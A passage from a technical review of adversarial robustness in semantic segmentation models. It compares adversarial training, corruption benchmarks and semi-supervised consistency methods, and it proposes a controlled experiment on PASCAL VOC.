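| Ordinary | 5 | 300 | 92.8 / 75.5 | 88.6 / 64.8 | 71.5 / 35.1 |

With two attack steps and 50 epochs, the model is fairly robust if it starts from the robust backbone and not robust at all if it starts from the ordinary one. With five steps and 300 epochs, the ordinary backbone does about as well. So on this dataset, the robust backbone mostly saves training time, by a factor of about six. The first row also shows that training only on attacked images isn't enough if training is short and the attacks are weak.

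Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, but by the standard measures it barely does so in these segmentation models. Halmosi and colleagues suspect that the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness remains, because the models still do badly under attack when scored by image-wise mIoU.

Results depend heavily on the network and the dataset. PSPNet with an older backbone, trained in the same way, reached only 11.2% mIoU on PASCAL VOC at 8/255. On ADE20K, a harder dataset of everyday scenes, the best scores among Croce and colleagues' models with five-step training were 17.2% at 4/255 and 5.3% at 8/255, down from about 30% on clean images.

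No later models seem to have clearly surpassed these models. Matyasko and colleagues still used them in May 2026 as the strongest robust models for PASCAL VOC and ADE20K. Croce and colleagues suggest that unlabelled data might make segmentation models more robust, as it has done for classifiers, but they did not test this.

### Noise, blur and weather

Papers on segmentation often use "robustness" to mean accuracy on noisy, blurred or foggy images, or on images from a new source. These tests are useful, but they don't measure resistance to attack.

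*SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) measures the robustness of 76 segmentation models to both image corruption and adversarial attack. It uses 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow and fog. The attacks are 20-step versions of PGD, SegPGD and CosPGD. L∞ attacks at 8/255 made almost all the models fail completely, so the results at that budget showed no meaningful relationship between the two kinds of robustness. Under L2 attacks, models that were more robust to corruption also tended to resist attack better, but the correlation wasn't strong. InternImage, one of the best models on corrupted images, had no robustness to the L∞ attacks.

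Consistency training is much more likely to help with corruption than with attacks, because the colour changes, blur and noise used in training resemble the corruptions used in testing. Bashir and colleagues' statement that cross-consistency training makes a model robust to small perturbations should not be read as a claim about attacks on pixels.

### What to expect from semi-supervised models

*SegMatch* (2023) is the closest work to a test of consistency under attack, but it uses attacks to augment its training data. It trains a model to outline surgical instruments and perturbs the unlabelled images adversarially to improve accuracy on new images, on the theory that a model that resists attack will also generalise better. The paper says that nobody had yet applied adversarial attacks to semi-supervised segmentation, although French and colleagues, and Ouali and colleagues, had already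 tried VAT on the same task.

The expectations in the rest of this section are inferences from the results on classifiers and supervised segmentation. Nobody has tested them on semi-supervised segmentation models.

Segmentation models trained for image-level consistency under random distortions should have an mIoU close to zero when attacked at 8/255. FixMatch classifiers had 0% accuracy under AutoAttack, and segmentation seems harder to protect, since even training on half clean and half attacked images failed. CutMix and strong colour changes are larger than FixMatch's distortions in some respects, but they aren't chosen to exploit the model's weaknesses either.

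Feature-level consistency should do no better at that budget, because it doesn't limit how far an attack on the image can move the features. Combining the two kinds of consistency improved UniMatch's clean accuracy, but there is no clear reason for it to help under attack.

A better encoder alone probably won't make a segmentation model robust. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) attacked PASCAL VOC models built on several self-supervised and supervised encoders, and every one lost between 73% and 83% of its mIoU. Replacing an older encoder with DINOv2, as UniMatch V2 does, should therefore raise clean accuracy much more than robustness.

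VAT on images is the most likely of the existing consistency methods to give some protection, but perhaps only against perturbations smaller than 1/255. It searches for a harmful direction, but it takes only one step and averages the loss over all the pixels. Even three-step adversarial training with labels failed against strong attacks at 8/255.

Adversarial training on labelled and pseudo-labelled images should give real robustness, especially if it starts from a robust backbone. Adding a consistency penalty might then gain a few more points. In classifiers, feature penalties helped most when labels were scarce, as they usually are in segmentation. But the benefit could also be smaller, because cross-entropy attacks on a whole image fail to target many of the pixels the penalty is meant to protect.

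### The missing experiment

A fair comparison would train one architecture several times with the same labelled images, unlabelled images and computing budget. UPerNet with a small ConvNeXt backbone on PASCAL VOC would be a good choice because published SEA scores already exist for it. With 1,464 of the 10,582 training images labelled, the comparison needs at least these variants:

| Variant | Use of the unlabelled images | Expected mIoU at 8/255 (inference) |
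| --- | --- | --- |
| Labels only | None | About 0 |
| Image consistency | Colour changes and CutMix | About 0 |
| Feature consistency | Dropout and noise on the encoder's output | About 0 |
| Both | Both, in separate passes | About 0 |
| Adversarial training | Attacked images with pseudo-labels | Well above 0, but below 34.6% |
| Adversarial training plus image consistency | As above, plus a penalty on changed predictions | Perhaps slightly higher |
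| Adversarial training plus feature consistency | As above, plus a penalty on changed features | Perhaps slightly higher |

All the variants should be trained from the same ordinary backbone, and then again from the same robust one. Otherwise a difference caused by the backbone could easily look like an effect of consistency. The adversarially trained variants should all use the same attack, with at least five steps. A further run for each penalty could replace the attacked images with randomly perturbed ones, to separate the effect of the penalty from that of the attack.

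The variants without adversarial training would probably all score about zero at 8/255, so testing only at that budget would not distinguish them. The tests should also include budgets of 0.25/255, 0.5/255, 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255. If feature consistency has any advantage over image consistency, it is most likely to appear at the smallest of these.

Each model should be tested with SEA and TsallisPGD, plus adversarial images made against the other variants, to check for gradient masking. The feature-consistency models should also be tested with an attack that directly targets the encoder's features.

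The results should include pixel accuracy with and without the background, both versions of mIoU, and, in a separate table, scores on noisy and blurred images. At least three training runs per variant would be sensible, because the variation between runs can be as large as the likely effect of a consistency penalty.
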